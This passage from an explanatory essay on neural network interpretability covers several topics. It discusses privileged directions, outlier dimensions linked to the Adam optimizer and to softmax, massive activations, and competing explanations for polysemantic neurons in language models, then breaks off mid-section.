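The simulations go further than the proof. Whittington and colleagues trained networks with five hidden ReLU layers on mixtures of six independent factors, with penalties on activity and weights. Neurons in every layer specialised in single factors when the mixtures were linear, but only those in the later layers did when the mixtures were nonlinear. Specialisation also depended on the factors being independent. In a simulated environment where objects moved around, separate groups of neurons represented location and objects, but the two became entangled when the objects always stayed in the same places. Many properties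 of text occur together, so even this theory would predict some mixed neurons in a language model.

### Moving and removing the privileged directions

SoLU and the energy penalties change several things about a network at once. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) isolated the effect of the axes by applying tanh along a new set of directions instead of along the neurons' axes. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, in this way. One network had 24 neurons but 48 privileged directions.

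Bird swept a cone with a half-angle of about 26 degrees through the planes between pairs of privileged directions and counted the activation vectors inside it. The count rose and fell in step with the new directions after training but not before, and the activations never clustered around the ordinary axes. There was no nonlinearity immediately before the layer Bird measured, so tanh could not have arranged the vectors this way directly, and the earlier weights must have learned to do it.

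In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025), the next step was to remove the privileged directions altogether. Bird compared ordinary tanh with an isotropic version, which treats all directions alike:

> *f*(*x*) = tanh(‖*x*‖) *x*/‖*x*‖

Here ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x*. This function shortens a vector without turning it, so it passes the symmetry test for every rotation. Both versions turn (2, 0) into about (0.96, 0). But the isotropic version turns (3, 4) into about (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction, while ordinary tanh turns it into about (1, 1). The activations tended to gather into separate clusters around the axes with ordinary tanh, but stayed spread out with the isotropic version. Bird found the same contrast with variants of Leaky ReLU, a nonlinearity that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. In preliminary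 results, the networks with clustered activations also reconstructed images less accurately.

These experiments are strong evidence that nonlinearities shape where activations lie, at least in small autoencoders, but weaker evidence that neurons have single meanings. Activations can cluster between the axes as well as along them, and a cluster near (1, 1) activates both neurons. Counting the vectors inside a cone also can't show what they represent, though Bird found some "grandmother neurons" by examining categories of images separately.

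Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, shows that an individual neuron means little when no direction is privileged. Any weight matrix can be written as a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis and another rotation, where the rotations may include reflections. If the nonlinearities on both sides are isotropic, the rotations can pass through them and merge with the neighbouring weights. This leaves only the stretches, so each neuron connects to one neuron in the next layer instead of all of them, and the network still computes the same function. Bird uses this to delete connections with very small stretches and to add spare neurons during training.

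In an isotropic network, someone could therefore turn a polysemantic neuron into a monosemantic one, or the reverse, just by rewriting the weights. The stretches give one natural set of axes, but those axes reflect how strongly the layer transmits each direction and needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise. For interpretability, Bird suggests choosing the axes by independent component analysis, a statistical method for finding directions whose activations vary independently.

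## Outlier dimensions in the residual stream

The architecture gives no coordinate of the residual stream a special role, but in trained transformers a few coordinates, called outlier dimensions, carry far larger values than the rest. *BERT Busters* (2021) isolated a handful of them in Google's language model BERT. Disabling them changed less than 0.0001% of the model's parameters but badly disrupted it. All six BERT-type models in the study had such dimensions. So did four other transformers, including GPT-2, though the effect of disabling them varied.

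In 2022 Tim Dettmers reported that some coordinates in large language models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. These outliers make quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits, harder. Four bits allow 16 levels. If the levels are spread evenly from −20 to 20, they are about 2.7 apart, so nearly all ordinary values are rounded to one of two levels.

A network might well have a few very strong features, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, were puzzled that these features would line up with the coordinates. If the axes are arbitrary, a strong feature should point in a random direction, and each of the *d* coordinates should receive only about 1/√*d* of its size. In a stream with 1,000 dimensions, a feature of size 20 would add about 0.6 to each.

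### Kurtosis as a test

To measure this alignment, Elhage and colleagues treated the coordinates of one activation vector as a sample of numbers and computed its kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails:

> kurtosis = average of (*h*ᵢ − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (*h*ᵢ − mean)²]²

The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like draws from a Gaussian, and a sum of Gaussians is Gaussian too. So if every feature has a random direction, the kurtosis of the residual stream's coordinates should be 3, the Gaussian value.

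A single outlier can greatly increase the kurtosis. In a vector of 999 standard Gaussian values and one value of 20, the mean is close enough to zero to ignore. The average square is (999 + 400)/1,000, or about 1.4. The fourth power of a standard Gaussian averages 3, so the average fourth power is (2,997 + 160,000)/1,000, or about 163. Dividing 163 by 1.4² gives a kurtosis of about 83. A random rotation of the vector would spread the outlier over all the coordinates and bring the kurtosis back to about 3.

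A high kurtosis therefore shows that some axes are special, but not that all of them are, since 999 of the 1,000 coordinates in this example are ordinary. Elhage and colleagues also warn that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove the axes are arbitrary, because features with Gaussian strengths would give the same value even if each had its own axis.

A typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional residual stream had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions, counting any coordinate whose value ever exceeded 6 in magnitude. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, and a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3.

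### Rotating the model

Elhage and colleagues first suspected LayerNorm, because it subtracts the mean and applies a separate learned scale to each coordinate, and both operations depend on the axes. They replaced it with a form of RMSNorm that has one scale for the whole vector. The new model performed equally well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Another possible cause was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might work better if it kept large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, the team rotated the trained model by multiplying every matrix that read from or wrote to the stream by the same random rotation or its inverse. The loss barely changed, which rules out any important effect of rounding when the model runs.

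Rounding might still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and reversed it when it wrote back, so the layers computed in one set of axes and communicated in another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both models performed about as well as the original, which suggests that training doesn't need particular axes for numerical reasons.

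The kurtosis of the stream itself was almost exactly 3 in both models. But in the shared-rotation model, the outliers reappeared when the team looked at the activations in the axes the layers used for computation. In the model with independent rotations, only small tails remained, mostly in early layers. So the outliers come from the computation inside the layers, and they become large only when many layers use the same axes.

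This left the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Elhage and colleagues attributed the outlier dimensions to it only provisionally, since they had reached that conclusion by ruling out other explanations.

### Adam's dependence on the axes

The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, *m*, and of its square, *v*. It then changes the weight by

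> learning rate × *m* / (√*v* + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. On the first step this amounts to keeping only the gradient's signs. A gradient of (4, 3) gives a step in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam steps along (1, 0), which is (0.8, 0.6) in the old axes. SGD steps along (0.8, 0.6) in both cases.

A direct comparison of Adam and SGD supports the diagnosis. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

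In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast in a 130-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Adam gave a kurtosis of 140, while SGD gave 3.2, or 5.0 with momentum, which averages recent gradients. The SGD models trained for eight times as long, and the one with momentum predicted text slightly better than the Adam model, so poor training can't explain its lack of outliers. Kaul and colleagues also built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule and rotates the result back. It produced a kurtosis of 3.0 with almost no loss of accuracy.

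However, the strong features could still be present with SGD without lying along an axis, as in the shared-rotation model. The largest activation fell from 432 with Adam to 13 or 18 with SGD, but a vector of length 432 spread evenly over 768 coordinates, the usual width for a model of this size, would have a value of about 16 in each.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam's rule in rotated axes that it updates during training. The paper measured kurtosis differently, first averaging each coordinate's size over many inputs, so its scale starts at 1 instead of centring on 3. In a 125-million-parameter model, SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved the model's predictions. Lower learning rates also helped, as did a larger ε, which makes Adam's steps depend less on each weight's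 history.

The architecture also mattered. He et al. confirmed that outliers appear even when normalisation has no learned scales, but found that removing the normalisation layers and compensating in other ways greatly reduced them. In models with 7 billion parameters trained with Adam, kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard architecture and stayed below 10 in the one without normalisation layers. Elhage et al. had ruled out only the parts of LayerNorm that depend on the axes, so normalisation might still contribute in other ways.

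Adam also benefits from the standard axes, though they are not the best available. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, randomly rotated the space of all a network's weights before applying Adam. Training slowed by 16% for GPT-2 and by 96% for an image transformer. Rotations confined to the weights leading into one neuron did no harm, and carefully chosen rotations made GPT-2 train faster. The outliers look like a side effect, because OrthoAdam and SOAP remove them without making the model worse.

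### A proof, and a trillion tokens with Muon

In August 2026, Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proved exactly which simple optimizers respect a rotation. The proof concerns pairs of matrices that affect the output only through their product, like the query and key matrices discussed earlier. Rotating both together turns a gradient *G* into *GQ*, where *Q* is the rotation. An update rule that uses only the current gradient rotates along with it if and only if it has the form

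> *H*(*GG*ᵀ) *G*

where *H* is any matrix that depends only on *GG*ᵀ. Rotating the gradient leaves *GG*ᵀ as it was, because *QQ*ᵀ is the identity, so *H* stays the same and the update simply becomes *H*(*GG*ᵀ)*GQ*.

Gradient descent has this form, and so does the basic step of Muon, a newer optimizer that sets all the nonzero singular values of its update matrix to 1. Singh shows that adding momentum does not break the symmetry. Rules that treat each coordinate separately and nonlinearly, like Adam's, do break it. Singh trained transformers that started out computing the same function, with query and key matrices that differed only by a rotation. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

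Singh's symmetry is inside the attention head, not in the residual stream. But rotating the stream also just multiplies weight matrices by a rotation on one side, and the updates of gradient descent and Muon again rotate with them, so neither optimizer favours the stream's coordinates. The proof explains how Adam can favour an axis, but not why a few values along such axes then grow so large.

*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025) provides the best evidence at scale. It describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with Muon on a trillion tokens. The model's excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. After 4-bit quantization, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while a model trained with Adam averaged 26.5.

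The result can't be credited to Muon alone, because the recipe also used a single normalisation scale in place of one per coordinate and added a learned projection to spread out large values from the word embeddings. The single scale probably matters a great deal. When Kaul and colleagues gave each coordinate its own scale again, kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose from 3 to 381. Separate scales and Adam each single out the axes, so removing the scales but keeping Adam, as in the earlier LayerNorm experiment, was unlikely to be enough to prevent outliers.

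### Massive activations on particular tokens

Outlier dimensions are large on most tokens. Massive activations are far larger, often a thousand times the average, but occur on only a few tokens, usually the first one in a text or a delimiter such as a full stop. The two are easy to confuse because massive activations also appear in a few fixed coordinates.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations arise. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and MLP layers separately. The fourth block adds huge values to the residual stream, and they persist because the stream is a running sum, until the 62nd block adds values of the opposite sign that cancel them. Almost any token can produce massive activations when placed first. In Qwen3 8B, 151,830 of the 151,936 vocabulary items did so.

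The gated neurons described earlier are well suited to producing such values. When *g* · *x* is large and positive, Swish(*g* · *x*) is almost equal to *g* · *x*, so the activation is roughly (*g* · *x*)(*r* · *x*). In the neurons responsible, *g* and *r* point in nearly the same direction, which makes the activation close to a square. If the input's component along that direction grows tenfold, the activation grows about a hundredfold. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map moves it towards the direction that activates these neurons. Gated neurons aren't essential, though, because Sun and colleagues also found massive activations, if smaller ones, in a model with no MLP layers.

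Normalisation then makes the vectors for these tokens nearly identical. If one of 4,096 coordinates is 1,000 and the others are about 1, RMSNorm scales them to about 64 and 0.06, which nearly erases the differences between tokens. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, replaced the normalised vector with a stored average and the model performed as well as before, so on these tokens the vector works like a constant in the model's weights.

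This constant is useful to attention. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, even if no earlier token is relevant. Many heads therefore put most of their weight on an "attention sink", usually the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. If the sink takes 90% of the weight, what the head copies from other tokens is a tenth as strong as it would be without the sink.

### Softmax as a second cause

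In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) concluded that outliers come from softmax and let a head scale its output to suit the context. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Adam explanation, because they counted only activations more than 1,000 times the average. That threshold selects massive activations and leaves out most ordinary outlier dimensions.

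Kaul and colleagues tested both causes together. They changed softmax so that a head could attend to nothing, by adding 1 to the denominator:

> softmax-1(*x*)ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / (1 + exp(*x*₁) + exp(*x*₂) + …)

They then trained 130-million-parameter models with each combination of softmax and optimizer. The last column gives the share of cases in which the first token received more attention than any other:

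| Softmax | Optimizer | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | First token gets most attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 515 | 142 | 53% |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 175 | 144 | 2% |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 42% |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 | 2% |

Changing the softmax nearly eliminated attention sinks and removed most of the first token's extra kurtosis, but made no difference to the other tokens. Changing the optimizer mainly reduced kurtosis on those other tokens and had little effect on the first token or on attention sinks. Softmax is therefore a second cause, mainly of massive activations, and Adam is the main cause of the outliers that appear on every token.

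Larger models fit this division. The attention layers in GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, include learned sinks. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS has neither massive activations nor attention sinks on real tokens, but still has outlier dimensions.

Softmax doesn't make massive activations inevitable. It makes attention sinks useful, and a massive activation is one way to create a sink. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step at the end of each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the share of attention sinks hardly changed (46.0% to 44.7%).

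How massive activations grow during training is less clear. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes their growth to weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. But when Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275.

### Frequent words

Persistent outlier dimensions seem to have functions of their own. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* argues that they rescale the rest of the vector during normalisation, and that this rescaling is essential for training. In the earlier example with 999 ordinary values, the single value of 20 makes RMSNorm shrink all the others by about 15%. Calling the rescaling essential seems too strong, given how well models without outliers perform, unless those models rescale their activations in some other way.

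In the last layer, outlier dimensions often favour common words. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports between 4 and 38 such dimensions in each of eight models, most of which were not outliers in earlier layers. Pythia-12B had 36 among its 5,120 dimensions. Setting those 36 to zero reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3% and made it predict a wider variety of tokens. Keeping only those 36 and setting the rest to zero made it predict "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 passages.

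Zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points, but this comparison is lenient because an ordinary coordinate is already near zero, so zeroing it changes much less than zeroing an outlier does. Replacing each coordinate with its average would be fairer. The shift away from common words is more convincing than the loss of accuracy, because general damage wouldn't obviously cause it. The final matrix, which scores the tokens, also tends to link these dimensions to word frequency. However, removing the outliers barely affected OPT-13B or Gemma-9B, so the pattern isn't universal.

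### Large values and readable coordinates

A coordinate can be special without representing anything about the text. If its value is 20 on every token, it can't distinguish a legal document from a recipe, even if the model performs badly without it. Chen and colleagues' stored average is the clearest case, since the model performed badly without the vector but didn't have to compute it from the input. The dimensions that favour common words come closer to having a meaning, but a few dozen of them together encode "the next word is probably a common one", so they don't each represent a separate concept.

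These features don't have to lie along coordinates for a model to work. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a trained model, which removes its outliers without changing its output. The strong directions remain after the rotation, but no single coordinate stands out. *QuaRot* then quantizes the model to 4 bits while keeping 99% of its accuracy on the benchmarks tested.

A direction can also matter to a model without being a fixed axis. Guda proposed in 2026 that the residual stream is organised around the direction of whichever token the model is about to predict, which changes with each prediction. This direction is closer to the axes along which activations vary most than a random direction would typically be. Guda finds its angle of 84 to 87 degrees from those axes striking, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction would typically be more than 89 degrees from any given axis.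 Guda's experiments on the model's behaviour are more informative. Scrambling the directions of greatest variation, after setting the prediction direction aside, usually changed the output within a token or two, while scrambling random directions took about 23 tokens to have an effect.

None of this counts against reading MLP neurons, whose axes would still be special if every model were trained with SGD.

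## Why a neuron responds to several things: superposition and the other explanations

Superposition attributes polysemantic neurons to a shortage of neurons, but they could also arise without a shortage. Features might lie between the axes even though nothing forces them to, or end up on the same neuron by accident. Sharing neurons might protect the network against noise. Or a neuron might first respond to one pattern and then spread to related ones. Researchers can test these explanations against each other by widening a network, retraining it or watching it learn, because the explanations predict different results.

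### Superposition and the price of a dimension

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a matrix *W* compresses a list of features *x* into a smaller number of dimensions, and the same matrix helps to recover them:

> *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *W* and the constants *b* to reduce the squared errors, each weighted by the importance of its feature.

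*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The network can store the difference, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and read the features back as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). It makes mistakes only when both features are present, because they cancel and it misses both. The expected squared error is 2*p*². If the network stored only one feature and always output 0 for the other, the error would be *p*. For features present 1% of the time, storing both cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Storing both is better whenever *p* is below ½, or below ⅓ if the network outputs the dropped feature's average instead of 0.

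With more features, some get a dimension to themselves, some share and some get nothing. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it receives:

> *C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ · *W*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

The features' capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. At the optimum, a little more capacity must bring the same benefit for every feature that shares dimensions with others, since otherwise moving capacity from one of these features to another would improve the network.

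Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. The result depends on each feature's importance, *v*, and on the features' kurtosis, *k*, which is high for sparse features. A feature gets its own dimension if *v* is above a threshold *λ*, gets no dimension if *v* is below 2*λ*/(*k* − 1), and shares dimensions with other features if *v* is in between. For example, if each feature is present on one input in 21, with values of equal size and either sign, *k* is 21, and features share if their importance is between *λ*/10 and *λ*. If *k* is 3 or less, no feature shares.

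The threshold *λ* falls as the network gets wider, so some features that shared dimensions get their own, while others that the network ignored start to share. Suppose the second most important feature matters half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. With *k* = 21, about nine features share dimensions for every one that has its own, however wide the network is, until the network runs out of features. So even if superposition is the right explanation, wider networks needn't have cleaner neurons, which makes the theory harder to test.

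These models are mostly about dimensions rather than neurons. Rotating *W* leaves every capacity unchanged, and the compressed layer in the first toy model has no nonlinearity to privilege its axes. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with a ReLU on that layer, using ten features and five neurons. As the features became sparser, neurons went from representing one feature each to representing several, and some networks had both kinds. But the ReLU did nothing useful in this task, and training produced networks that avoided its effect where possible. In another experiment, the network had to compute absolute values, which made the ReLU necessary, and features again lined up with neurons.

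### Features between the axes, with room to spare

In the earlier example, legal texts and recipes lay on two diagonals, which made the neurons polysemantic without superposition. But if a nonlinearity makes features tend to line up with neurons, why would these features lie on the diagonals?

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* suggests several reasons why a neuron may respond to more than one feature. Training may stop at a good solution that isn't the best one. Sparse features make this more likely, because if two independent features are each present in 1% of inputs, only one input in 10,000 contains both, and separating them properly for that input brings little benefit. Features that tend to occur together may also share a neuron because one blended measurement is nearly as useful as two.

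Sometimes the task itself calls for mixing. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

> *xy* = ¼(*x* + *y*)² − ¼(*x* − *y*)²

For *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A network with four ReLU neurons learned an approximation of this method, with similar results across random starting points. Someone who varied *x* and *y* separately would find neurons that respond to both and might call them polysemantic, although there are only two features. But if *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* are considered the real features, there is no polysemanticity to explain. The mixed neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex raised the same question.

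The essay does not demonstrate any of this in a large model, and its author doubts that correlations or useful mixing can explain the most obviously unrelated pairs in language models. Unfinished optimisation is a more plausible cause of those pairs.

### Sharing by accident

Features can also share a neuron because of the random weights a network starts with. *Incidental polysemanticity* considers a network with more neurons than features. For each feature, some neuron happens to start with the strongest connection. Training strengthens useful connections, and if something also favours sparse activity, that neuron becomes the only one representing that feature. A neuron that starts with the strongest connection to both dogs and aeroplanes may end up representing both.

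The number of such collisions is easy to estimate. With *m* neurons, the chance that two given features start on the same one is 1/*m*. Among *n* features there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

> *n*(*n* − 1) / 2*m*

For 100 features and 1,000 neurons this is 4,950/1,000, or about 5, even though the network has 900 neurons to spare.

Only some collisions last. The experiments used a network like the first toy model, without the constants *b*, and showed it one feature at a time. If two features have weights of the same sign on a neuron, each wrongly triggers the other's output, so training shrinks at least one of the weights. If the signs are opposite, the final ReLU removes the error, and the collision doesn't cause either weight to shrink. Half of all collisions are of this second kind, which leaves about *n*²/4*m* polysemantic neurons. The experiments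 fitted this formula fairly well for 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, where the predicted number falls from 64 to 4.

An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations' absolute values, pushed features towards single neurons. That sum is 1 for (1, 0) and 1.41 for (0.71, 0.71), so the penalty is lower when a feature lies on an axis than on a diagonal. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares, is the same for both. L1 also shrinks every weight at the same rate, while training strengthens a useful weight in proportion to its size, so weights above a certain size grow and the others disappear. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later paper by Lecomte and colleagues, reports that noise in the neurons can also make features share a neuron by accident.

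Accidental polysemanticity is common only if the network has few spare neurons. By the formula, a quarter of the neurons are polysemantic when there is one neuron per feature, but only one in 400 when there are ten neurons per feature. Eliminating the last few cases takes many more neurons. For 100 features, the network needs almost 5,000 neurons before the expected number of collisions falls below one.

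It's also unclear how well the experiment represents real networks, which seldom use an L1 penalty on activations. A commenter predicted that features would share neurons much less if each training example contained several features at once. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together, which is reasonable but doesn't establish how rarely they must do so for this much sharing to persist. Every lasting collision in this experiment puts one feature on each side of zero, so someone who counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately would find no polysemanticity. A ReLU neuron's activation can't be negative, so the network would need another way to tell the two features apart, such as the context in which they occur.

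This arrangement, with one feature positive and the other negative, is also how two features share a single dimension in superposition. We therefore can't determine from a neuron's final weights whether it represents both features because the layer had too few neurons or by accident. Many unused neurons in the same layer would suggest an accident. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes copying the neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise and training further, in the hope that each copy will come to represent one feature. This might separate the features, but it wouldn't show why they shared a neuron, because the extra neuron would also relieve any shortage.

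### Redundancy against noise

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that sharing can make a network more reliable. They consider dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction *D* of the neurons in each layer. If a layer can carry an amount of information *C* and the code has no redundancy, each layer loses a fraction *D* of what remains. After *N* layers, the amount left is

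> *C*(1 − *D*)ᴺ

With suitable redundancy, each layer can repair the damage from the previous one, so *C*(1 − *D*) survives regardless of the number of layers. If dropout removes 20% of the neurons in each of ten layers, about 11% of *C* survives without redundancy and 80% with it.

Redundancy doesn't have to make neurons polysemantic. To protect two features *a* and *b* against the loss of any one neuron, a network could give each feature two identical neurons, for a total of four. But it could do the same job with three:

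> *a*,  *b*,  *a* + *b*

Any two of these three neurons are enough to work out both features. The saving depends on the third neuron responding to both. Redundancy therefore favours polysemantic neurons when neurons are valuable enough that keeping fewer spares is worthwhile.

Marshall and Kirchner looked for redundancy in trained networks by measuring how the variance of the activations is distributed over directions. If a few directions account for most of the variance, the code is probably redundant. In an image network, they found some redundancy in the early and late layers and less in the middle. More dropout generally increased redundancy. In a language model, the variance was spread more evenly.

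This is reasonable evidence of redundancy, but not of polysemantic neurons. Rotating the axes doesn't change how much variance lies along the main directions, so the measurement would be the same whether those directions matched single neurons or mixtures of many. Four neurons that hold two exact copies of each of two features would look redundant, even though each neuron responds to only one feature. A better test would be to train networks with different amounts of dropout and check whether individual neurons respond to more unrelated things as dropout increases.

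### Growth from one pattern to its neighbours

Cammarata thinks most of the apparent polysemanticity remaining in modern networks comes from what the essay calls recursive generalization. A neuron begins by responding to one pattern and then extends to related patterns, each of which can lead to others. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the final neuron could easily think it combined two unrelated things.

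The essay doesn't present this as a mathematical theory, but a likely mechanism is simple. A network tends to give "diy" and "do it yourself" similar vectors, so a neuron that responds to one will respond slightly to the other. If its output helps in both cases, training will strengthen the second response. The accidental sharing of a neuron by dogs and aeroplanes also begins with a slight overlap that training amplifies, but that overlap comes from random weights rather than a real similarity.

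Cammarata's idea goes back to a subsection of the 2021 paper on CLIP's multimodal neurons, when it was harder to follow neurons through training. Cammarata has since retrained InceptionV1's original architecture and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and reports that they expanded to respond to reasonably related things. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main role and about 7% had two related ones. Cammarata's team did not yet understand the other 2–4%, some of which could be due to accidents or superposition.

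The weak point of this explanation is the word "related", because people are good at finding connections between almost any two things. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. The link could be that the two words share an ending or that Colorado has tornadoes, but the pairing could also be chance. To test whether such connections are real, one could mix the actual pairs with pairs drawn at random from different neurons, and ask judges who don't know which is which to rate how closely each pair is related.

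Some neurons look polysemantic only because of how people describe them. Shone and Dunlap found one that is active in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it promotes the word "John". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns more generally that one word with several meanings can be mistaken for several unrelated concepts.

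### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the simplest version of each explanation's predictions.

| Explanation | If the network is wider | If training starts from another seed | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | More features get their own neuron, but rarer ones may begin to share | Partners change if features are interchangeable, but recur if correlations favour them | Features move between shared and separate dimensions, sometimes suddenly |
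| Features between the axes | No clear change, since there was already room | Mixtures change, unless the task or correlations require them | Features never line up with neurons, though a rotation could separate them |
| Accident | Collisions fall in proportion to 1/*m* | Different features collide | Features that share at the end already overlapped at the start |
| Redundancy | Sharing depends more on noise than on width | Details change, but the amount of redundancy stays similar | Sharing grows as the network learns to resist noise |
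| Recursive generalization | Broad neurons split into narrower ones | Related things share again, perhaps in other combinations | One pattern comes first and its neighbours follow |

Cammarata's retrained image networks had broad neurons when small and specific ones when large, which fits the last row best. Evidence on size from language models is harder to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, but a smaller share of its total. The larger model could have several narrow neurons in place of one broad one, or it could spread features over more neurons.

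*Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, found that polysemantic structure in language models carries over between architectures and training methods. This is strong evidence against accident as the main cause, because random starting weights wouldn't keep combining the same features each time a model is trained. It doesn't rule out superposition, because two models trained on similar text could still combine the same features. Cammarata describes superposition as nearly arbitrary packing, but Elhage and colleagues found that correlations strongly influence which features are combined. Their toy networks tended to combine features that never occur together and, when possible, to separate features that do.

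Superposition and recursive generalization might be distinguished by which features share a neuron. Superposition tends to pair features that rarely occur together, while recursive generalization tends to pair features with similar meanings or uses. "diy" and "do it yourself" fit both explanations, since a writer seldom uses both at the same point in a text. More useful pairs would be similar features that often occur together, or dissimilar features that never do.

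The outputs of neurons provide the most direct evidence against superposition. A neuron's output always lies along one line, so if the neuron helped to represent two unrelated features, its output would normally blend them. Other neurons would then have to cancel the unwanted part. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their method might miss concepts that don't correspond to a particular word, but it would have to miss a great many to hide widespread superposition of this kind.

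The evidence favours growth into related patterns as the main cause in the networks studied so far, though much of it comes from Cammarata's own observations. Several causes could still act on the same neuron. A shortage of neurons could force features to share them, random initial weights could determine which neuron each feature starts in, and similarity could determine which other features join it. Error correction could also create a shortage, because neurons that protect existing features aren't available for new ones.

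Researchers have shown accidental sharing and the allocation of capacity only in small networks whose features they chose themselves. To calculate capacities or count collisions in a large language model, they would first need a list of its features. The usual way to get one is to train a sparse autoencoder, which already assumes that the features are sparse directions. Even without a list, researchers could follow a random sample of neurons through the saved checkpoints of an open model and record whether the neurons' unrelated responses were there from the beginning.

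## Neurons in language models: specialists, dead units and sparse firing

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), working at OpenAI, found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a product review was favourable. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained the model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which ones were positive. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, and kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 units.

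They then trained a classifier on this summary, with an L1 penalty that sets most units' weights to zero, and found that it relied almost entirely on one unit. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units. The model wrote favourable reviews when they held the unit at 1 during generation, and unfavourable ones with an occasional positive remark when they held it at −1.

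So this unit held almost everything the summary recorded about sentiment. It's harder to tell whether the unit held anything else, since the model was trained only on reviews. Sentiment is also unusually useful for predicting reviews, because it affects word choice throughout. A model of general text must track thousands of properties, and researchers needed a way to search for the neurons that represent them.

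### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a property of the text. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success doesn't show whether one neuron represents the property or a thousand do. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore limited each probe to *k* neurons and varied *k* from 256 down to 1. They searched for more than 100 properties in seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

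A search for French text, for example, has five steps:

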